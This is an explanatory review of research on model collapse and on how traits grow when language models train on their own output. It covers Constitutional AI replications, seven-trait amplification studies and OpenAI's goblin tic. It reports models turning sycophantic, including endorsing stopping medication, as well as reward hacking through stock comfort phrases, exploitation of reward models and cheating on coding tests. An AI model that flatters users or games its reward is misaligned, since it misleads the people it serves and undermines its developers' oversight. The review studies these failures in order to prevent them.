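The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The data added in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the estimated weights 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the first model's error by 10 and accumulation by 1.55. After 100 rounds, the factors are 100 and 1.63. If each round replaces the data with a larger and larger synthetic set, the error grows with the logarithm of n, reaching 5.2 times the original after 100 rounds.

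Researchers disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that accumulation only delays collapse and that collapse can persist when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only unlimited growth in error. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts any model that does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulation fails to prevent collapse in the regression example. Ten rounds' worth of real data would have reduced the first model's error to a tenth or less, whereas accumulation raises it by 55%, so the final error is at least 15 times what it could have been. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reserves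 the term "total collapse" for a far more extreme outcome, in which the model has converged on a single token.

Models can also lose detail while their average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with models that generate faces. With accumulated data, later models still produced varied faces but no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories in new images. They could still reconstruct glasses from a photograph, so they had retained that information.

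### What fresh data and restarts change

Work from 2026 asks how much outside data a loop needs. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a model that estimates the probabilities of the next token in a given context. In each round it trains on n tokens, of which a share α comes from fresh human text and the rest from the previous model. If R(t) is the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, then

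R(t) = R(0) + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² · R(t − 1)

Diversity shrinks by this same factor, (1 − 1/n), under pure copying. When α = 0, the two calculations describe the same loss, because the expected probabilities never change. All the error then comes from chance concentrating probability on fewer tokens, and R(t) equals the average diversity lost since the original distribution.

With n = 1,000 and no fresh data, the error eventually reaches 1,000 times its initial value. If a tenth of the data is fresh, the error levels off at 5.2 times its initial value, and if half is fresh, at 1.3 times. If the dataset grows without limit from round to round, any constant share of fresh data drives the error to zero. The error can still fall to zero when the fresh share declines towards zero, provided the share declines slowly and the dataset grows fast enough.

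Accumulating old data doesn't achieve this. In the same setting, with equal batches, it keeps the error below about 2.6 times the first model's, but the error eventually rises from round to round. Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a more general limit. For a common class of loss functions, if a method uses only data derived from the original sample, some method using the sample itself does at least as well. A second round may still improve a model that made poor use of its data the first time. The limit doesn't apply if something outside the loop selects the outputs. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) makes this distinction for programs, where compiling or running the code gives information about correctness that the model's own approval doesn't.

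Bakshi and Chakraborty trained a GPT-2-style model on film plots from Wikipedia. Perplexity rose steeply when the model trained only on synthetic plots, but stayed fairly stable when these accumulated alongside the original plots. The model improved in one of the two settings that included fresh human-written plots in every round, but the paper is inconsistent about which one.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how much of the damage comes from sampling alone. Le trained simple models that predict each word from the previous two, using 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model trained on a new dataset of the same size. Le also calculated how many rare words should survive if chance were the only cause of loss, without fitting any parameter to the results. These are the results after twelve rounds:

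| Training data in each round | Rare words remaining | Predicted from chance alone | Perplexity on human text, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 20% | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 49% | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 86% | 1.3 |
| All data from earlier rounds | 100% | – | 1.3 |
| Output filtered to favour rare words | 56% | – | 12.3 |

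For these models, sampling accounts for nearly all the loss of rare words. The filter in the last row preserved more of them but made the models considerably worse at predicting human text, so keeping rare words doesn't guarantee quality. A filter that favoured text resembling a human reference sample had the opposite bias and left only 2% of the rare words.

Le got a different result with OPT-125m, which restarted from its pretrained weights in every round and sampled at temperature 1. After ten rounds of training only on model output, its data still contained 59% of the rare words, compared with the 33% expected from sampling alone. Le's explanation is that a word can vanish from the data and later return because the pretrained weights can still produce it. Even so, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102.

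Restarting has another advantage when facts change. Le trained models on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between rounds. Models that continued training remembered more than restarted models when the facts stayed the same, but they also gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

Restarts didn't prevent decline in larger models either. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, had LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B generate 50,000 passages per round for ten rounds, and each time fine-tuned the original model on the latest passages. They report that, as predicted, rare constructions disappeared before common ones and irregular word forms gave way to regular ones. The same happens when people pass a language along a chain of learners.

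One of the experiment's measures, which scores how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose to a peak of 0.47 in the third round before falling to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who tested this after three rounds would have seen only improvement. Discarding a random 30% of the passages didn't prevent the fall, but it was prevented by keeping the passages that a separate model scored highest on comprehension tasks. Because the experiment used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling, chance alone can't explain the decline.

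Riis describes how such losses make prose generic. In the models he analyses, which predict each word from the few before it, a distinctive phrase can vanish even though all its words survive, because the model loses the context that led to it. The model then falls back on a shorter context and produces the common continuation instead. If people publish whatever the models write, the text settles into a state that short-range word patterns describe completely, but if they select for quality or correctness, more complex structure can persist. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow his equations exactly.

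The practical advice is fairly consistent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* recommends including human data in every round and limiting the share of synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) restarts from the same base model each time and fine-tunes it on all the verified data collected so far.

### How a flaw in revised answers reached the final model

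Self-training can damage a model in a single round. In *Constitution or Collapse?* (April 2025), Xue Zhang replicated Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, and a flaw in the model's revisions spoiled the result in one pass through the method's two stages.

Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, using answers written by GPT-4. The model then criticised and revised its answers to harmful questions, following Anthropic's published prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each harmful question twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. Zhang then trained the model on about 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

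The training made the model safer. On HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of 40.8%. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, which rates answers in two-turn conversations out of ten, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, or 9.8%. Most of this loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell only from 6.84 to 6.63.

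But the final model sometimes couldn't end an answer. It repeatedly invited further questions and wished the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat as well as to use emojis, and it extended the repetition to whole sentences.

Both training stages could preserve this flaw. SFT makes a string of emojis more likely along with the safer advice. The fine-tuned model then writes both answers in each preference pair, and either may contain repetition. GPT-4o compares them for harmfulness, and a repeated farewell isn't harmful. If both answers are equally repetitive, DPO does little to reduce the repetition, just as it did little about the 80 °C in the bread example. If the safer answer is more repetitive, DPO reinforces the repetition too. This could happen often if polite closings make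 an answer seem safer, but Zhang didn't measure how common repetition was in the chosen and rejected answers.

"Collapse" here means repetitive output. Zhang connects it with the research on recursive training, but the mechanism differs from sampling drift, in which rare features disappear by chance over many rounds. Here the flaw was common in the data, and training copied and extended it. The paper suggests that a larger model would have been more robust, since Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem, but the two projects also differed in their data and training methods.

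Zhang proposed having a stronger model clean the revisions, and later did this in a Stanford course project described in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and cut-off endings from the revisions before supervised fine-tuning. It then did the same to both answers in every preference pair before GPT-4o judged them. The second cleaning was necessary because a model trained on clean revisions can still produce some repetition. Zhang told GPT-4o-mini not to add anything or make an answer more or less compliant, so that the cleaning wouldn't distort the preferences.

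Zhang reports that both training stages were stable and free of collapse, but the evidence comes only from measurements taken during training. The SFT loss fell smoothly from 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell slightly, from 1.20 to 1.14. Zhang had prepared tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition, but hadn't run them on the new models.

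Training curves are weak evidence on this point. They mostly show how a model scores text it is given, but the repetition appeared when the model was writing freely. Zhang notes that the new curves match the healthy portion of those from the first project, which ended with a model that repeated itself. The second project also used almost twice as many preference pairs, so even a clear improvement might not be due to the cleaning alone. Running the repetition test on models trained identically except for the cleaning would show whether cleaning reduces repetition.

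This kind of cleaning also fixes only problems that are visible in the text itself. GPT-4o-mini could remove the fourth "Have a great day!" because it was plainly a repetition. But it was instructed to preserve the meaning of each answer, so a fluent revision that recommended water at 80 °C would have passed through both cleanings unchanged.

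## When a trait grows stronger from round to round

Zhang's model learned to repeat its farewells in one round because repetition was already common in its data. A milder tendency might behave differently over many rounds, for example if a model flatters its users slightly and its developer keeps training it on its own answers. Sampling drift has no direction on average, so flattery will grow in nearly every training run only if something favours it in every round. That could be the model's own tendency to flatter or the preferences of whoever selects the data.

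### The argument from iterated learning

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue that a model's own bias can be enough to strengthen a trait from round to round. They draw on iterated learning, a concept from cognitive science. In studies of iterated learning, each person in a chain learns something, such as an invented language, from examples the previous person produced. A slight bias that all the learners share can grow as the language passes along the chain.

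The argument treats a language model as a Bayesian learner. Each learner begins with a prior P₀(h), its degree of belief in each hypothesis h before it sees any examples. A hypothesis can be as abstract as "answers flatter the user". After the learner sees examples d, its belief in h is proportional to

p(d | h) · P₀(h)

where p(d | h) is the chance that h would produce those examples. The learner adopts the most probable hypothesis and uses it to write examples for the next learner, who starts from the same prior.

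Suppose there are only two hypotheses: a flattering style, which flatters in 70% of answers, and a candid style, which does so in 30%. Each learner starts with a 75% prior for the flattering style, sees three answers from its predecessor, and picks the more probable style. It picks the candid style only if all three answers are candid. A candid predecessor produces three candid answers 34% of the time, and a flattering one about 3% of the time. Learners therefore switch to flattery often and rarely switch back. In the long run, about 96% of them adopt the flattering style, well above the prior of 75%.

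Ren and colleagues state the stronger result that learners become certain of a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If something filters the data between learners, that hypothesis is a peak among those that pass the filter.

The growth depends on learners adopting the most probable hypothesis. If they instead chose at random in proportion to their beliefs, 75% of them would end up flattering, the same share as in the prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a chain of learners that choose this way to find a model's prior. Larger samples also slow the growth, because the data then outweigh the prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* notes that the 50,000 passages per round in its experiment would slow the growth of a bias without eliminating it.

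Ren and colleagues tested the theory by having a model invent acronyms, using examples from the previous round as its prompt. Of the 20 starting examples, between two and ten were common words. When at least four were common words, their share eventually rose above 92%. When the researchers passed on only uncommon acronyms, the share of common words ended between 22% and 50%.

Another of their experiments suggests that checking for correctness may not restrain a bias. Four models had to infer which objects switch on a light, and the prompt's wording nudged them towards the rule that one object, a screen, does not switch it on. A program then checked each proposed rule against the starting examples. With this check, every model's rules became more accurate, but the biased rule was at least as common as without it. The program couldn't reject the biased rule because rules with and without the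 bias fitted the examples equally well, much as a flattering answer can pass a fact check.

The experiment closest to ordinary training measured answer length. Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and the researchers used the best and worst for DPO. Over many rounds, the answers grew much longer than those of the SFT model or a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept the answers helpful, but too strict an instruction made them less helpful.

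This is good evidence that a trait can grow, but not that the model's own bias caused the growth. The judge may have favoured long answers too, and changing its instructions changed the outcome. The weights also carried over from round to round, whereas in the theory every learner starts from the same prior.

The theory predicts that a trait will grow only if the original model already favours it. If a developer implants a trait that the original model lacks, and restarts training from that model every round, the trait should fade.

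### Political slant in GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether political slant grows from round to round when no judge is involved in the training. GPT-2, a small early model, was fine-tuned on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote every article by continuing it from each 64-token block. The next model was trained on these versions, and the process was repeated for ten rounds. A classifier trained on human-written news measured the slant.

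GPT-2 produced 46.8% right-leaning articles before fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced set. The right-leaning share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of training on model output. Centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so nearly all the growth came from a drop in left-leaning articles.

The models always chose the most probable token, which may explain much of this. As the previous section showed, decoding that favours likely options can make them more common with each round. If a model is slightly more likely to continue a passage in a right-leaning way, always choosing the top token can make it do so every time.

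The text also deteriorated. By the tenth round, one article consisted largely of the words "the president", and the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. A classifier trained on real journalism is unreliable on text like that, so the earlier rounds are better evidence than the later ones.

Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in every round, or accumulating all earlier data, largely prevented the decline in quality. Either method also reduced the right-leaning share to about 42% by the tenth round, below GPT-2's starting share.

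In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles. Keeping 10% of them in the data again preserved quality, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that a bias can grow without model collapse. This conclusion seems right, but the original articles were all centrist, so the model was moving towards its original data and not beyond it.

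They also argue that the two processes involve different neurons. Of the 9,216 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weight changes that tracked changes in slant and 1,033 had weight changes that tracked changes in quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is about what we'd expect if the processes were unrelated, but it doesn't show that each process has its own set of neurons.

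A simulation in the paper's appendix repeatedly fitted a curve to 100,000 samples from the previous curve, enough that chance had little effect. The curve shifted and narrowed over ten rounds when the fitting gave extra weight to samples that were likely under the previous curve, but it stayed where it was when every sample counted equally.

### A direct test with seven traits

In May 2026, Roe and colleagues reported testing amplification in newer models of up to 70 billion parameters and with a wider range of traits. The seven were sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), mystical effusiveness ("bliss"), pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment" (here, giving reckless financial advice).

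The experiments started with a seed model trained on a few examples of a trait. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) experiments, the seed model answered open-ended requests for advice, the original model was trained on those answers, and the resulting model wrote the next batch. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold is high enough to exclude most noise from the judge, but a run can't meet it if the seed model already scores above 85.

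Most traits faded or stayed level. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost completely by the sixth round. The bliss trait held steady with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and with enough data it could last at least 20 rounds without growing.

The researchers then repeated cases of growth with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements in sampling and training. In two of the main tests, growth returned in none of ten runs for the lucky trait and in five of ten for sycophancy. The full set of replications gives these totals:

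| Trait | Growth with the same seed model | Growth with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted training | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Roe and colleagues describe amplification as brittle, which fits most of these traits. Growth that appears only with small samples and disappears with a new random seed looks a lot like sampling drift. Hopelessness is an exception because it grew again in more than half the runs with the same seed model.

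The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the number of seed examples precisely, and a difference of two could create or remove the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 raised the seed model's score from about 5% to 40%, and 18 examples took it past 80%. When they retrained the seed model, it often didn't have the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

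The researchers also tested training on documents, because future models will learn from web text that earlier models wrote. Each model continued text from an ordinary opening line, and the next model trained on the result. Three traits made sense in this format. A trait grew in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%). In the cases the researchers highlight, a trait grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some of this growth persisted when the learning rate and batch size changed, so it was less fragile than the growth in the SFT experiments.

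All 270 trials restarted from the original model each round. When the researchers instead kept training one model on its own documents, they still found no amplification. This result and the similar ones for hopelessness in the table suggest that carrying the weights over from round to round isn't enough to make a trait grow.

These results agree better with iterated learning than they first seem to. The original models had little of the implanted traits, so their priors would pull restarted models away from those traits. Training on more answers would weaken that pull, which could explain why more data helped a trait persist.

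### When the model's newest answers always win

Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO. They first trained Qwen3-4B on 100 pairs of answers. The chosen answers showed a trait, and the rejected ones were the model's ordinary answers. In each later round, the latest model wrote the chosen answers, the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest model. No judge compared the answers. The setup represents users who always prefer the newest model.

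The lucky and bliss traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes nearly to their maximum. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, so comparison with the original model wasn't essential.

When every round restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared. The researchers tried to restore it with more aggressive settings, but scores rose only when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset. Even then, scores stopped rising after the second round.

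A continued model keeps the updates from every round, while a restarted one has had only a single round of training, however many rounds came before it. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from the total amount of training. The largest restarted runs partly address this concern, since they used 600 pairs per round, nearly four times the usual maximum of 160.

### How a small preference compounds

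A short calculation shows why continued preference training can have such a large effect. In the ideal result from the first section, training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

Divide the possible answers into those that show a trait, with reward r_T, and those that don't, with reward r_0. If a share s of the reference model's answers shows the trait, adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other gives

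s_new/(1 − s_new) = w · s/(1 − s), with w = exp((r_T − r_0)/β)

The rescaling changes both totals by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the odds of the trait. Training therefore multiplies those odds by w. If rewards vary within the two groups, w is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers with the trait, divided by the average of exp(r/β) over its answers without the trait.

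In continued training, each new model becomes the next reference, so t rounds multiply the odds of a trait by w^t. Restarted training returns to the original odds each round and multiplies them by w once. If w = 1.5 and a trait appears in 1% of answers (odds of 1 to 99), one round raises it to 1.5%. Five continued rounds raise it to 7%, ten to 37% and twenty to 97%, while restarted training stays at 1.5%. A developer who looked only at the first few rounds could easily miss the growth.

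A slight preference can produce w = 1.5. With β = 1, judges need to prefer answers with the trait 60% of the time, but with β = 0.1, one of the values in the DPO experiments, 51% is enough. If judges prefer the trait 60% of the time and β is 0.1, w is about 58, so one round has the same effect as ten rounds with β = 1.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derive the same rule for a different training loop. People pick a favourite from each batch of K outputs, and the next model trains only on the favourites. With very large batches, t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Eventually only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Smaller batches slow the process, because no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round.

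In practice, DPO departs from the simple model, partly because it rarely reaches the ideal result. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, each round usually made one pass through 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate, so the change also depended on the learning rate and batch size. A trait may also share wording with other behaviour, and training then changes both together.

The value of w also changes when the latest model always wins. If the latest model shows the trait no more often than the original, the pairs don't favour the trait, and w is 1. As the gap between how often the two models show the trait widens, w grows.

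Suppose a model can give only two kinds of answer, one with the trait and one without. Let R be the latest model's odds of showing the trait, divided by the original model's odds. Among pairs in which only one answer shows the trait, that answer wins R times as often as it loses. If DPO reached its ideal result, it would therefore multiply the odds by w = R^(1/β). In a restarted round, this factor applies to the original model's odds, so the new ratio is R^(1/β). In a continued round, it applies to the latest model's odds, so the new ratio is R · R^(1/β).

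With β = 1, a restarted round gives exactly the same ratio as before. Continued training squares the ratio each round. If the first round raises the trait from 1% to 1.5%, four more rounds of continued training raise it to about 2%, 5%, 21% and 87%.

With β below 1, however, ideal training would amplify the trait even with restarts. At β = 0.1, a trait that had reached 1.5% would jump to 37% in one restarted round. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4 and saw no such jump, presumably because their rounds were too short to approach ideal training. Restarting may therefore have worked so well partly because each round was weak. Restarted DPO produced growth in only one configuration, which had more data and a learning rate that didn't decline. This supports the explanation, although the ideal calculation does not predict that the growth would stop, as it did.

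### Whether incoherence limits the damage

Roe and colleagues argue that amplification tends to be self-defeating because models become incoherent as a trait grows. In some of their SFT runs, one lucky model reached nearly the maximum score with answers that were almost entirely emojis, and models with amplified hopelessness ended up apologizing in loops. Developers would notice problems this obvious before releasing a model.

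But the traits that matter most may not have this protection. In the SFT runs where sycophancy grew, the models settled into stock praise but stayed fluent on the surface. They endorsed plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A user who wanted approval might see nothing wrong with these answers.

Continued DPO also avoided much of the loss. In most runs where the lucky trait grew, the judge's coherence scores stayed high. The models also had more plausible choices for each next token than before, so they weren't converging on a single stock answer. Coherence fell sharply in three runs, which combined a weak penalty with many pairs. In one of the highlighted DPO runs, sentences became very short by the fourth round. A bliss model produced lines such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Such writing is repetitive but grammatical, and a developer who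 relied on the judge's coherence score would probably miss the problem.

Measures against model collapse might remove the protection that incoherence provides. When Wang and colleagues mixed real centrist articles into every round, the text stayed coherent while the slant grew. Many of the incoherent models in the seven-trait study came from SFT on a few dozen examples per round, so a developer with more and better data might avoid the incoherence without removing the preference that drives the trait's growth.

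Incoherence limits the damage only if someone notices it and stops training. A trait is usually merely frequent before it becomes absurd, and a developer can release a model at that stage. The next section describes how OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins.

### When restarting helps

Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. If developers continue training, they recommend tracking undesirable traits that human raters like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. They also suggest interrupting DPO with SFT on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset, but they haven't tested this.

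*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also supports restarts. It examined loops in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward model, raising its score without a matching gain in quality. Restarting from the SFT model each round, with the preference data from all rounds combined, consistently reduced this problem and produced better models. Models that continued from the previous round did not recover after exploiting the reward model a second time. These results also depend on combining the data, which let later reward models learn from a wider range of answers.

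Restarting discards unwanted changes, but it also loses any wanted changes that the new data can't restore. It can't remove a trait that the data carry forward, as they do in the first section's example of selected warm answers and in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyse.

Adding human data can limit the trait's growth, but the amount matters. Suppose selection multiplies a trait's odds by 1.5 each round, and a share α of the training data is human text in which the trait stays at 1%. While the trait is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by roughly 1.5(1 − α) and adds a little from the human text. The trait stays rare only if that factor is below 1, which requires more than a third of the data to be human. The trait levels off at about 1.9% if half the data is human, but climbs to about 70% if only a tenth is. A tenth was enough to prevent most of the damage in the model-collapse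 experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, so an amount of human data that protects quality may do little to limit a trait that selection consistently favors.

All these calculations assume that preferences stay the same. Users might tire of flattery once every answer contains it, which would reduce w, or they might come to expect it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models how preferences and outputs change together, and identifies drifting preferences as a separate risk.

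It is also uncertain how far the evidence from the seven traits applies to commercial training. Roe and colleagues used small datasets, single-turn prompts and 12 evaluation questions per trait, and trained only open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They found that using ten or a hundred times as many examples had little extra effect, but caution that this may not hold at pretraining scale. Their DPO results come from a 4-billion-parameter model and pairs in which the newest answer was always the preferred one. Real users sometimes prefer the older answer, which would weaken the push towards a trait, but a commercial developer may train on far more pairs in each round.

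## How a verbal tic spreads through a family of models

A trait that grows in training can be as small as a phrase. Bai and colleagues saw an early example in 2022, when they ran the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI for too long. The over-trained models could be too harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or could add stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, then told the user they were "valued and worthy" and offered to listen, although nothing in the question suggested the user was in distress.

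A model compared pairs of answers, and its choices determined the reward for harmlessness. Under one principle, it chose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. A kind closing sentence makes nearly any answer look friendlier and is unlikely to make it more harmful, so adding one was probably an easy way to earn a higher reward. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

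Several changes seemed to help. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, and they used all 16 principles for the labels, which made the scores more robust. They also limited the confidence of the model that compared answers. When this model reasoned before choosing, it usually committed to one answer in its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Keeping them between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and keeping them between 40% and 60% helped more. Models trained without a limit gave more extreme answers. The researchers judged this by reading the answers and didn't count the stock phrases.

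The first section's formulas show why such a limit could matter. A 99% preference for one answer corresponds to a reward gap of ln 99, about 4.6, while a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. With β = 1, ideal training would multiply the preferred answer's odds by 99 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second. The limit doesn't change which answer the judge prefers, so a phrase that the judge always likes will still spread, but more slowly.

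### OpenAI's account of the goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI explained why its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users reported phrases such as "ovens are filthy little goblins" and "brutal little goblin of a dynamic", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the investigators to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

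Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, reports that mentions of "goblin" apparently rose nearly 40-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated again and found these mentions concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

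Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made the mentions about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. But people who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games, which could explain some of the difference.

OpenAI's examination of the training is stronger evidence. OpenAI compared answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning and that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A difference in topic can't explain this, because each comparison was between answers to the same task.

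The percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was, though, or what the reward favoured. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions. If the scores barely changed, another playful word could easily take the place of "goblin".

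It is also unclear whether people or a model made the judgements behind the reward. Mother Jones refers to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal.

### How the habit left its prompt

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned creatures with and without that prompt. The mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

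The same percentage increase can add very different amounts, but it leaves the ratio between two rates unchanged. Suppose one Nerdy answer in 100 mentioned a goblin at first, and one ordinary answer in 10,000. After a tenfold rise, the rates would be one in ten and one in 1,000, so Nerdy answers would still mention goblins 100 times as often. Equal growth therefore can't have produced a 78-fold difference by itself. Much of the difference presumably came from the prompt's request for playful language and from what Nerdy users asked about.

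In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues examined when a habit learned under one prompt spreads to others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that always included the word "goblin", using one of 15 system prompts each time. They measured the habit's narrowness as the rate of goblin mentions under the training prompt minus the average rate under the other prompts. They did the same for sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests, training 120 models in all.

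When a model learned the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, while under some other prompts it mostly stayed with the prompt it was learned under. Zhao and colleagues explain this with the idea of a default persona, the character a model shows when no system prompt asks for another. If a prompt leaves the model close to its default persona, training under that prompt changes the default too, so the habit also appears under other prompts. To test this, they measured before training how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The farther a prompt moved them, the more narrowly the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

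In one set of tests with a playful system prompt, goblin training produced a narrowness of about 62 percentage points. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that the habit spread, because narrowness measures the gap between the rates with and without the prompt, which can widen while both rates rise. In the example above, goblin mentions increase tenfold both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the gap grows from about 1 percentage point to almost 10. The training also differed, since OpenAI's reward merely favoured answers with creatures, whereas Zhao and colleagues put a goblin in every example.

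A model's earlier training also affected how far new habits spread. When the researchers taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt and then trained it on goblins again under other prompts, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. This is unsurprising because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins by default. More informatively, the first stage also reduced narrowness when the two stages taught different behaviours. A developer who trains a general assistant first and a special personality afterwards may therefore find that the personality's habits spread further than expected.

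Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy, a penalty on changes to a reference persona, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It kept habits more confined to the prompt under which the model had learned them. In a reinforcement learning experiment, it cut cheating on coding tasks from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A similar penalty might have kept mentions of goblins within the Nerdy personality, but it wouldn't have stopped them from reaching a later model if OpenAI reused Nerdy answers as general training data.

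### What the reused answers added

OpenAI describes the spread as a feedback loop with five steps. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence that OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
| Some of the rewarded answers contain a tic | The reward scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of datasets |
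| The tic appears more often in the answers the model writes during training | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Developers use such answers for SFT | Many examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data contained "goblin" or "gremlin" |
| The model becomes more likely to produce the tic | No separate measurement |

Even the fourth row is incomplete, since OpenAI doesn't report how many examples it found, what share of the data they accounted for, or which model generated them. OpenAI says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded tic, especially if developers reuse the outputs, and doesn't estimate how much the reuse added to the reward's own effect.

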